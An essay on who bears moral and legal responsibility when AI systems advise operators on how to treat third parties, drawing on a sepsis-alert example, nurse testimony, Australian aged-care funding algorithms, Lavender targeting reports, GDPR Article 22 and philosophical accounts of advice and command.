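# AI systems that advise an operator on how to treat another person: who is morally responsible

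## The three parties and the kinds of responsibility

Some AI systems assess one person and advise someone else on how to treat that person. A hospital alert prompts a nurse to test a patient for infection. A risk score helps a judge or a caseworker estimate how dangerous someone may be. In these settings, a human makes the final choice, and the person assessed lives with the result. When the result is bad, the blame could in principle fall on the human who acted, the people who built the system, the organisation that installed it or, on a minority view, the system itself. Who deserves it depends on what each of them could control and know, and on what "responsible" means, because the word covers several relations.

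### The sepsis case

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body's organs start to fail. Suppose a hospital buys a system that scans patients' electronic records for early signs of it. The system flags a man with a fast pulse, a fever and low blood pressure, and the ward screen shows the alert "Possible sepsis. Start antibiotics and intravenous fluids." The nurse on duty, who has six other patients, orders the treatment without waiting for a doctor, as a standing protocol allows. But the man has a virus and a failing heart, not sepsis. His body already holds too much water, and the extra two litres collect in his lungs. He spends a week in intensive care.

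The man and the ward are invented, but the error is plausible. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) discusses AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis patients. Electronic records miss some of the fluid that a body loses, so such a system could recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. The two litres are also realistic, since the traditional minimum in critical care is 30 millilitres per kilogram.

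Six steps lead from the record to the harm, and different people can alter each of them.

| Step | In the sepsis case | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | The system takes in pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results | Staff who enter the data; the hospital, which decides what the system receives |
| Inference | The system computes a probability of sepsis | The developer |
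| Recommendation | The probability passes a threshold and the alert appears | The developer and the hospital, which set the threshold and the wording |
| Choice | The nurse decides whether to follow the alert | The nurse; indirectly the hospital, through staffing and protocols |
| Act | Fluid runs into the man's vein | The nurse, a colleague who steps in, or the man himself if he refuses |
| Effect | His lungs fill | Anyone who notices in time and stops the drip |

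The nurse can stop the sequence at the fourth step, but she has no part in the inference and can't correct it. The developer shaped the inference months earlier but can do nothing about it that night. The patient could perhaps mention his heart, if he is awake and someone tells him what the drip is for.

### Who the parties are

The adviser is the AI system that assesses a person and issues a recommendation. The operator is the human who acts on the recommendation or overrides it, and the affected person is the one who was assessed and who bears the consequences. The developer built the adviser, and the deploying institution gives it to operators and sets the rules for its use. People often fail to distinguish the adviser, the developer and the institution when they complain that "the AI" got something wrong. In the sepsis case, that complaint could mean that the developer trained the model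 on poor data or that the hospital set the threshold too low.

Longin (2023), in *The Social Role of AI Advisers*, distinguishes AI advisers from systems that run largely without human instructions. An adviser informs a human or recommends something, and the human stays in the decision. Longin's examples range from shopping recommendations to medical diagnosis. The two differ a good deal in questions of blame, because a shopper who follows bad advice wastes their own money, while a doctor who does so hurts a patient. When AI helps people with their own decisions, there is a natural standard for good assistance, which *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes in terms of a person's capacity to understand, revise and take ownership of the future that the system makes salient. That standard is hard to apply when a system assists a nurse, because the future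 at stake is the patient's.

Full automation falls outside advice because the system acts without an operator's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, because a model that scores a loan applicant differs in law and in risk from an agent that declines the application and files the refusal. One example in the book is a proposal for live face recognition at Indian railway stations, where a watch-list match would lead to detention with no governed step in between. If an officer checked each match before anyone was stopped, the system would become an adviser, at least on paper. But with 22 million passengers a day and one false match per thousand, officers would face about 22,000 false alerts daily, and it's doubtful that they would exercise much judgment. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of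 Justice applied the rules on automated decisions to a third party's credit score where the lender relies on it decisively, even if the lender formally makes the decision.

### From information to default

An adviser's output can influence the operator weakly or strongly. The ward screen has little influence if it only charts the man's temperature and blood pressure. A score ("sepsis risk 78%") has more, as does a ranked list of options, such as the list of cancer treatments that IBM's Watson for Oncology produced for doctors. An instruction to start fluids is stronger than either. A preset default is stronger still, such as an order form that opens with the fluids already ticked, so that the nurse must untick the box to avoid giving them.

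A chart of temperatures only provides information. A score becomes a recommendation when somebody ties an action to it. The hospital may well do this rather than the developer, for instance by setting a rule that any patient above 70% gets treatment. Workplaces can create defaults in similarly informal ways. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of workplace AI, found organisations that expected staff to start from the system's recommendation when making their own professional judgments.

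Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, report a proposal that hospitals should deploy only tools that present information, not tools that recommend a decision, until lawmakers have revised product liability, because clinicians who follow a wrong recommendation risk absorbing all of the liability. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, give a reason to doubt that this would help much. If a system calculates a probability in an opaque way, and its selling point is that it calculates better than a clinician can, the number will influence the decision just as a recommendation would. That seems right for a score that nobody on the ward can check, but it's less convincing for a temperature chart, which the nurse can compare with the patient's condition.

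Developers have an interest in describing their products as merely informative. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) examines a recruiting tool whose provider says the tool makes no decisions. The paper concludes that this claim can't fully absolve the provider, because recruiters base their decisions on what the tool supplies.

### Causal, role, legal and moral responsibility

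Porter and colleagues adapt a fourfold division from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility, the least demanding kind, requires only that someone's conduct was *a* cause of the outcome. Under the test they borrow from legal theory, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The alert, the nurse's order, the two litres of fluid and the man's weak heart together suffice for the harm, but without the order the rest do not, so the nurse is causally responsible. By the same reasoning, the alert is a cause, and so is the hospital's choice of a threshold low enough to trigger it. The weak heart also passes the test, so being a cause is not enough to make something blameworthy.

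Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The nurse has the task of responding to alerts and the moral duity to look after her patients, and the two can conflict when she has seven patients. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clearly stated, achievable with the support available, and free of such conflicts. Hospital roles aren't always clearly stated. Habli and colleagues note that doctors set the general plan for a sepsis patient while nurses make the minute-by-minute changes. It isn't obvious which of them should question a fluid alert in the middle of the night. An AI system can have tasks, but on Porter and colleagues' account it has no duties, because it can't choose to act differently.

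Legal responsibility means being liable to be punished or to pay compensation. To win a negligence claim against the nurse in a common-law country, the patient would have to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach caused his injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty covers. Her employer might well have to pay in her place. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame, and it doesn't always coincide with legal liability. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosopher Antony Duff observes that a person who carelessly breaks a vase is to blame for it, although English law convicts people of criminal damage only if they acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

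Writing on hospital AI tends to blur these kinds of responsibility. One review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, says that people often conflate legal liability, clinicians' duties, hospital governance and vendors' obligations. Another, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 13 papers that agree that the clinician remains responsible, and two that add that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly share influence over decisions. "The clinician remains responsible" could mean that the nurse has a duty to check the alert, that a court may hold her liable, or that she deserves blame if things go wrong. An argument that she has this duty doesn't by itself show that she deserves blame.

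### Answerability

Duff calls the stage between causing a harm and deserving blame for it answerability. Suppose you find your parked car damaged, and a stranger tells you he drove into it. You shouldn't blame him yet, but you can expect an explanation and fairly criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He might justify what he did (he swerved to avoid a child) or excuse it (the steering failed although he maintained the car carefully). Either answer averts blame while accepting that he had to explain the damage. If he has no good answer, you can presume he is to blame. Duff thinks moral answerability is strict, meaning that people have to answer even for harms they cause without any fault.

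So the nurse owes the patient an answer whether or not she did anything wrong. She could offer the justification that more than 40% of hospital patients with septic shock die, so treating a likely case quickly may have been worth the risk even though it went badly. Or she could offer the excuse that nothing she could see pointed to heart failure. But she can't explain why the alert fired. Only the developer and the hospital are in a position to do that, so telling the patient "the system flagged you" is a partial answer at best.

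Philosophers also use "answerability" in other senses, some of them tied to a person's evaluative judgments. Duff's sense suits the ward better because it starts from what one person may properly demand of another.

### The control and epistemic conditions

Whether the nurse's answer clears her of blame depends on two conditions that go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that she had enough control over what she did. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what the act involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives an example in which the epistemic condition isn't met because someone flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect.

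The nurse seems at first to be responsible as far as control goes, because nobody forced her to act and she could have left the bag on its hook. Habli and colleagues accept that clinicians satisfy both conditions for their final choice, but consider this account incomplete, since clinicians can't alter how the system reaches its output and often can't tell how it did. Outside pressure narrows the choice further. Smith and colleagues imagine a clinician whose national advisory body has approved a system, whose hospital has paid for it, whose insurer expects its use and whose patient has asked for it. Such a clinician can still refuse, but few people would call the consequences trivial.

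According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), a blameworthy person plausibly has to be aware of the act, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The nurse knew that she was giving fluid, but she didn't know that the patient had heart failure, which made the act wrong. She presumably knew that fluids can harm some patients. Some philosophers think such general foresight is enough, while others require foresight of the particular kind of harm. She certainly knew that she could call a doctor instead.

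Ignorance excuses a person only if the ignorance isn't their own fault. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button, thinking it's a light switch. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, breaks her arm. John has an excuse unless he threw away the staff booklet unread or ignored the warning sign above the button. Similarly, a nurse on the ward would have no excuse after skipping the training session on what the system can't detect. If the hospital never held one, the hospital is at fault instead. Some philosophers add that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. On this view, blameworthy ignorance is rare.

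Small changes to the sepsis case affect how responsible the nurse is. If she listened to the man's chest, heard nothing unusual and found no mention of his heart in the notes, her ignorance seems blameless. If his ankles were visibly swollen and she never lifted the blanket, she should have known. If she saw the swelling, but the protocol forbade her to withhold fluids without a signature from a doctor she couldn't reach, she had the knowledge but little control.

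Habli and colleagues think that calling a system "only advisory" leaves clinicians with two poor options. Either they form their own view of the patient, and the system adds little, or they accept its advice blindly and weaken both conditions for responsibility further. This dilemma seems too stark for alerts. An alert can usefully tell a nurse which of seven patients to examine first, even if she then examines him properly. The dilemma is more convincing for a system like AI Clinician, which recommends doses that a clinician can't easily check. Habli and colleagues also conclude that nobody involved, including the developers and safety engineers, robustly meets the traditional conditions for responsibility for the system's own outputs. This may leave a responsibility gap, where blame seems called for but no one qualifies for it.

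### Responsibility before and after the event

All of this is what philosophers call retrospective responsibility, which is assigned after the harm. They contrast it with prospective responsibility, the duties someone has beforehand. The two are connected. We hold a captain responsible for a shipwreck because the captain had charge of the ship's safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* adds that it isn't appropriate to hold people fully responsible afterwards if their duties were unrealistic to begin with. A hospital that expects one nurse to verify every alert on a busy night has arguably given her an unrealistic duty.

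Smith and colleagues use the connection to argue that the developer can also be responsible. A company that sells a system in order to influence treatment intends to affect patients, so in their view it owes them a duty of care, much as a clinician does. If it breaches that duty and could reasonably have foreseen the harm, it shares the blame.

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a hospital in Shenzhen that has put such a division of responsibility into writing. Developers are responsible for proven design flaws, insufficient training data and known errors they failed to correct. Clinicians are responsible for the final decision, and the hospital for training, deployment and record-keeping. If the recommendation and the clinician's judgment were both wrong, administrators, the developer and independent experts review the case together. The sepsis case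 would go to joint review unless the nurse had skipped the mandatory check, in which case she would be liable.

Some duties arise only after a harm and don't depend on blame. A customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop may owe the shopkeeper something even if the customer is blameless, because otherwise the shopkeeper, who did nothing, bears the whole loss. The same reasoning applies when the harm is a week in intensive care.

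### Why the third party matters

People are responsible *to* someone as well as *for* something. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI makes this relation central and recommends asking to whom an agent is responsible. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) draws on the Declaration in its study of human-AI military teams. The question hardly comes up with ordinary advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own headache and takes the wrong pill chose to ask and to follow the advice, and that choice accounts for at least part of the risk. On the ward, the hospital chose to install the system and the nurse chose to follow it, but the patient made neither choice, so neither can count as his consent.

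AI agents that act on a user's behalf raise the same problem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that the person who grants permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 items of its corpus, but the people affected rarely got notice or a way to challenge what the agent did. In medical ethics, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the patient's voice: patients choose among the treatments on offer, but that choice doesn't clearly extend to the tools behind the offer, even if ideally patients could refuse them. The man with the failing heart didn't ask for the alert or decide to follow it, and he may not have known about it.

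## When a recommendation is no longer advice

The alert in the sepsis case was worded as an order ("Start antibiotics and intravenous fluids"), although the hospital would probably describe the system as advisory. The difference matters for blame because someone who takes bad advice usually has to answer for taking it, while someone who obeys an order can sometimes refer the complaint to whoever gave it.

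### Counsel and command

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), thought that people confuse counsel with command because both use the imperative, as in "Do this". Someone who commands expects his will to be reason enough, whereas someone who counsels argues that the action will benefit the listener. A command can therefore oblige a person who has covenanted to obey, but counsel can't oblige anyone, "because the hurt of not following it is his own". But Hobbes adds that counsel becomes a command if a person covenants to follow it.

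Neither definition fits an alert well. A sepsis model presumably has no will of its own, and the treatment benefits the patient, not the nurse. Hobbes's reason for thinking that counsel can't bind doesn't apply here either, because if the nurse ignores a correct alert, the patient is the one harmed. But his remark about covenants does apply. A nurse who takes a job and accepts the hospital's protocols has promised to act on certain alerts. So the same alert could be counsel in one hospital and, in effect, a command in another where the protocols require nurses to act on it.

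### What happens to responsibility when someone obeys

David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, argues that a binding command gives the subordinate more than a reason to act. It also moves moral responsibility for the act to the superior. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To command someone is to put them under an obligation by declaring that you are doing so.
2. Anyone who imposes an obligation by declaration also takes on responsibility for its fulfilment.
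3. A subordinate obeys when they act because of the command, and not because of the other merits of the act.
4. So when a subordinate obeys a binding command, the superior becomes responsible for the act, and the subordinate stops being responsible for it.

Owens's main example is a soldier whose officer orders him to confiscate a car that the army turns out not to need. The soldier can send the angry owner to the officer, and he needn't feel guilty, though he may well regret what happened. But if James leaves his family for the day because his friend Tom asks for help, he can't pass his family's complaints on to Tom, even if loyalty obliges him to go. At most, they share the blame. Owens thinks expert advice also differs from command. A patient may have a duty to follow her doctor's advice, perhaps because she owes it to her family to stay healthy, but the doctor doesn't create that duty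 by announcing it.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Owens supports it with the example of promises, which also create obligations by declaration. If Ann could make Ben responsible for her whereabouts just by promising to meet him, she could escape blame whenever she liked. So the person who makes the declaration must be the one who takes on the responsibility.

The main objection is that obeying a wrongful order doesn't excuse anyone. Owens accepts this for atrocities, because he thinks only binding orders shift responsibility and an order to commit an atrocity doesn't bind. He also holds that the subordinate must check that the order comes from the right person and isn't unconscionable, and that the subordinate remains responsible for how he carries it out. But Owens thinks many mistaken orders do bind. He doesn't say how mistaken an order must be before it stops binding,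 because that depends on what justifies authority.

This leaves many medical cases unresolved. An order that will fill a sick man's lungs with fluid is much worse than an order to take a car, though it isn't an atrocity. Nurses also have duties to patients that don't come from the hospital, and it's hard to see how a hospital protocol could cancel them.

Owens considers the further worry that blame depends on what people knew, what moved them and what they caused, and that nobody can change these facts by declaration. He replies that the subordinate does have to answer, but that pointing to the superior can be an adequate answer. This seems right about answerability but less convincing about blame. The soldier had no idea that the car was unnecessary, so it's fair for him to refer the owner to the officer. But if a nurse can see that the fluid will probably harm the patient and gives it anyway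 because someone told her to, "ask my manager" is a poor answer, even if the manager is more to blame.

On Owens's account, a superior who gives a command has to intend to bind someone and take on responsibility for the result. A sepsis model doesn't do this in any obvious sense. If its alert has the force of a command, that force comes from the hospital's protocol, so the hospital is the natural party to hold responsible.

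### A test for advice

Together, Hobbes and Owens suggest that a recommendation is advice only if the operator is allowed to decline it, can bear the consequences of declining, and actually considers declining. These conditions are worth separating because they affect responsibility in different ways.

If a rule forbids the operator to decline the system's recommendation, the recommendation is a command. If that command is binding, Owens's argument applies, and whoever made the rule is responsible for the result.

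An operator who has permission, but would lose her job for using it, is more like the bank clerk in Owens's example, who injures a colleague because a robber is pointing a gun at him. The clerk has an excuse, and the robber is responsible for the injury. Excuses come in degrees, so the threat of a mild reprimand excuses much less than the threat of dismissal.

An operator who is free to decline a recommendation but never considers doing so has received neither an order nor a threat, so Owens's account does not relieve her of responsibility. She might have another excuse, such as that the hospital sends her forty alerts an hour, but she would have to argue for it separately.

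The requirement that the operator actually consider the advice is the most disputable part of the test. A patient who does whatever her doctor suggests without thinking about it has still received advice. Owens himself says, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that people who can't weigh the reasons for themselves set their own contrary reasons aside when they follow an expert. The requirement makes more sense when the advice is about a third party. The trusting patient has at least chosen whom to trust with her own body. If a nurse stops considering whether alerts are right, her patient gets a treatment that no human has thought about, and the hospital can still call it a nurse's decision. To meet the requirement, the operator only has to look at something that could change her mind and have enough time to change it. An AI adviser plausibly becomes a decision-maker when nearly all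 approvals are thoughtless, though not because of a single one.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis alert appeared in the hospital's system, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. He warned that because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

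The journalist Hilke Schellmann tells this story in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). Johnson's newsletter *The Age of Algorithmic Deference*, based on a conversation with Schellmann, retells it as a case of an algorithm that generated an order for fluids. In Schellmann's own version, the screen prompted urgency, and a protocol turned that urgency into an order. The difference matters because it puts people between the alert and Hart, who received a command from a colleague applying the hospital's rule. If he had obeyed before he saw the catheter, he could reasonably have referred complaints to the charge nurse and the hospital. Once he had seen it, that answer would have been much weaker.

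Schellmann reports no discipline against Hart. The evidence on discipline comes mainly from Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2023. According to *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of the Journal's story in Becker's Hospital Review, an alert flagged a patient for sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She said hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. So she drew the patient's blood, as the protocol required.

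On Beebe's account, it was the doctor who had permission to decline the alert. It was advice to the doctor, but for Beebe it was closer to a command with a right of appeal. The risk of discipline also favored following the alert. Suppose a nurse is 80% sure that an alert is mistaken. If she gets approval and overrides it, she has a 20% chance of being wrong and facing discipline. If she follows it, she runs no such risk, though she will probably do something pointless to the patient. A nurse who thinks only about her own position will therefore follow the alert.

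It's unclear how often hospitals punish nurses for this. Beebe, a union representative, was describing what could happen to her. National Nurses United, the American nurses' union, demands a right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge", which suggests that its members worry about punishment but doesn't show how often it happens.

Other mandatory rules leave the recommendation as advice. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Schellmann that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, and that policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. The rule requires nurses to look at the patient, which takes them away from other sick people, but it doesn't dictate what they do once they get there.

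### Australian aged-care assessments

In Australia, an assessor interviews an older person who wants help at home and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding. The government says the tool follows fixed rules and isn't AI, and the national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system* also calls the algorithm rules-based. The test applies whether or not the tool is AI, because it depends on what the assessor may do with the result.

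The tool shows its result with two buttons, ACCEPT and OVERRIDE. It lets assessors change one ongoing level of home support to another, but My Aged Care (2026), the official user guide from June of that year, warns that they "must not undertake this action". If an assessor does it anyway, the delegate who signs off assessments must not approve it. Assessors also may not give ongoing services to someone whom the tool finds ineligible. They can substitute some other kinds of care, such as a short-term restorative programme or an end-of-life pathway, when the rules allow. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement for the purpose of subsection 583(6)* (2025) states that decisions on ongoing home-support levels are automated.

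So for the ongoing level, the result isn't advice at all. The assessor clicks ACCEPT on something that she has no permission to refuse.

Aged-care assessors lost the power to override results only recently. Official guidance from May 2025 still let them adjust results, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025). The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports later evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government had already decided, before the 2024–25 budget, to remove the override, and that the change took effect on 1 November 2025.

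At the inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, had already told Parliament that the algorithm first "relies on assessors documenting their advice", according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). In that description, the algorithm makes the decision based on the assessors' advice.

Assessors still control what they enter, and small differences can greatly change how much a person receives. In *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, a story for Michael West Media, Claudia Weisenberger (2026) reports an example that the researcher Kathy Eagar gave the inquiry. Two people with otherwise identical needs differ by one point on a functional score, and one gets about $41,000 while the other gets $80,000. Eagar also said that only about a fifth of the tool's 622 questions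 affect the result, so an assessor can record something important that has no effect.

On Owens's account, an assessor is responsible for a careless entry, just as the soldier is responsible for damaging the car while he confiscates it, but she isn't responsible for what the algorithm does with accurate entries. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports a complaint by the independent MP Monique Ryan that the department blames assessors for bad results. The department may have a point if the entries were wrong, but if they were accurate, it is blaming assessors for following its own rule.

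The department defends the rule on the grounds that money is limited and standard results allocate it consistently. That could justify taking the decision away from assessors, but then the department has to answer for the results. Nobody knows how many of them are wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a critical report in October 2026, but it didn't test whether the results were clinically correct, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes. Weisenberger reports that there have been 834 formal challenges since the programme began and that only 13% of completed reviews changed the result. That might mean the algorithm is usually right, or that reviewers apply the same rules and so get the same answer.

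The rule may change. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reported that by early July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to restore the override, despite opposition from the governing Labor party. According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority. It evidently hadn't become law by October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors had no authority to replace results and recommended legislation to let delegates do so. In late November, Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) carried a similar recommendation from a parliamentary committee. The government plans to allow reviews in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, but ordinary results would remain as binding as they are now.

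### Lavender

In military targeting, the dispute is about whether operators consider rejecting a recommendation. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

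The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and military directives.

According to the military, Lavender only supplied information and the analysts made the assessments. The officers say they had permission to reject a name but hardly ever considered doing so. The 20-second check is damning mostly because it was meant to confirm that the target was a man. It would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who had no connection with any armed group. At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 mistakes, and this check would miss most of them unless most were women.

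If the officers' account is right, Owens's argument does little to excuse an individual officer. An order to work through a list quickly is not an order to kill a particular man, and an order to kill people without checking who they are may well not be binding. The commanders who set the pace would share responsibility, but the officer would still be responsible too.

### Where the law draws the line

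Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of conditions under which such decisions are lawful. Under the proposal, automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

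The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment (case C-634/21) removed part of the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any system with an operator. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after it received a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and said that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the lender wouldn't have the information the applicant needed, and the agency wouldn't have to provide it.

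The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. In terms of the test, lenders were free to decline the recommendation but rarely did. The judgment gives the agency duties of its own, and it doesn't excuse the lender, which was not ordered to follow the score. It also doesn't specify how much a lender must rely on a score for that reliance to count as "strongly".

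Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person about it, let them give their side, and offer them a way to challenge the result and have a human look at it. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the extent of profiling is relevant to whether there is. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards don't apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the outcome. A public authority remains legally responsible for the decision, and Huq argues that it also has a duty to inquire into the system's reliability.

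"Meaningful" involvement presumably excludes an official who approves everything unread, and the word would be hard to apply to an Australian assessor's click on ACCEPT. The difficult case is an official who reads each file, thinks about it for five minutes and agrees with the score 98 times out of 100. She considers declining, so on the test above she is taking advice. A UK court could well find her involvement meaningful, in which case the people she assesses get none of the Article 22C safeguards. An EU court could accept that she works carefully and still find that she draws strongly on the score, because the question in *SCHUFA* is how far the score determines the result, and in her case it nearly always does.

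## What an adviser answers for when someone else acts

Whoever issues a command is responsible for it, even if it is phrased as a recommendation. When the recommendation is genuine advice, the person who followed it could have refused, but the adviser may still bear some responsibility. Lawyers and philosophers have debated this question for human advisers, whose cases are simpler in one respect because nobody doubts that a human adviser can deserve blame.

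In an invented example, a furniture wholesaler keeps paying its suppliers twice and hires a consultant to find out why. She finds fourteen double payments in a year, all entered under the login of an accounts clerk called Marek. Without asking who used the login, she recommends dismissing him. The manager reads her report, agrees with it and dismisses Marek. It later emerges that three colleagues regularly used Marek's login because the firm had never given them their own, and that Marek made only two of the fourteen mistakes.

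### The argument from free choice

The usual defence of the consultant is that she only advised. Rutter, in *Even the most special advisers still only advise*, applied the same thought to Dominic Cummings, the adviser who became the big story of Boris Johnson's government, and concluded that this shouldn't let Johnson off the hook. That seems right, but it's a claim about Johnson. Clearing the adviser as well takes a longer argument, which goes roughly like this:

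1. The manager could have rejected the consultant's advice.
2. He accepted it freely, and he knew what he was doing.
3. When someone freely and knowingly does something, responsibility for the act and its results doesn't extend back to people who merely influenced them.
4. So the consultant isn't responsible for the dismissal or for what it did to Marek.

If the conclusion is right, the consultant is not to blame for what happened to Marek, but we can still blame her for writing a careless report, much as we blame a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody.

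Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, which resembles what Anglo-American criminal lawyers call the autonomy doctrine. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* (2023), quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams's version. On this version, someone who acts after the first actor "replaces him as the responsible actor" if the later actor is old enough, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and under no pressure that the first actor created. The manager knew that he was dismissing Marek, but he wrongly believed that Marek had made fourteen expensive mistakes. If full awareness includes knowing facts like that, he lacked it, and the doctrine doesn't protect the consultant. People often ask for advice because they lack knowledge, so many advisers would lose the doctrine's protection in the same way.

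Tony Honoré's *Causation in the law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives a reason to want some limit like premise 3. When a student passes an exam, her parents, teachers, doctor and boyfriend and whoever paid her grant may all have made it possible. If the success belonged equally to all of them, it would no longer be distinctively hers, and Honoré thinks people would lose part of their sense of who they are. This is a reason to give the student special credit, but it doesn't show that her teacher deserves none or that the consultant deserves no blame.

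Honoré also reports the objection that a rule for explaining events may be the wrong rule for assigning responsibility. An explanation of why Marek lost his job could reasonably stop at the manager's decision, but there is no obvious reason to stop there when deciding who owes him an apology.

### Inducement and mere advice

H. L. A. Hart and Honoré defended a version of premise 3 in their book *Causation in the Law*, with an exception that covers advice. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, they hold that a later voluntary act normally breaks the causal chain. If I start a fire and an ordinary breeze spreads it, I caused the forest fire, but not if a stranger pours petrol on the flames. A voluntary act may not break the chain, though, if the first person provided an opportunity that people are known to exploit, such as by leaving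 a car unlocked in an area with a lot of theft. The same is true if the first person gave the second a reason to act, by bribing, advising or persuading them. We then say that the first person "induced" or "procured" the act.

On this view, an adviser can still be responsible when someone freely acts on the advice. Honoré is more cautious in his later encyclopedia entry. He says that if one person coerces or deceives another, we naturally say that the first caused the second to act. We often wouldn't say this about weaker kinds of influence, though they resemble causation in some ways and the law often imposes responsibility for them. Mere advice seems to be one of these weaker kinds.

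Wiland, in *Moral advice and joint agency*, distinguishes commands from advice in a way that may help separate inducement from mere advice. A command is meant to create a reason to act, while an adviser normally points out a reason she thinks already existed. A bribe, like a command, is meant to create a reason. If the consultant offers to halve her fee once Marek has gone, she gives the manager a new reason, but if she tells him about a clerk who really did make fourteen mistakes, she points out a reason he already had.

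The consultant's actual advice fits neither description well. She thought she was pointing out a reason to dismiss Marek, but most of that reason didn't exist, because twelve of the mistakes weren't his. The manager's apparent reason came only from her report. So mistaken advice is arguably closer to inducement than correct advice is, even when the adviser is honest.

### Causation, intention and role

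Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, rejects the common assumption that a government adviser has no responsibility for what officials do on her advice unless she deceived them or did something else they couldn't have expected. People excuse advisers by appealing to causation, intention or role, each time treating one of these as the only test of responsibility. Thompson argues that none of them works as the only test, although each may have a place, after substantial changes, in a full account. The reasons given below for agreeing with him come from applying his claim to the dismissal case.

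Thompson's causal test in *Political Ethics and Public Office*, which he calls "deliberately weak", counts a person as a cause if the outcome wouldn't have happened but for something they did or failed to do (Dobel, 1988, reviewing the book in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*). The consultant easily counts as a cause of Marek's dismissal if the manager had no thought of dismissing anyone before he read her report. In that case, someone couldn't use this test to argue that the manager's decision caused the dismissal and the report did not.

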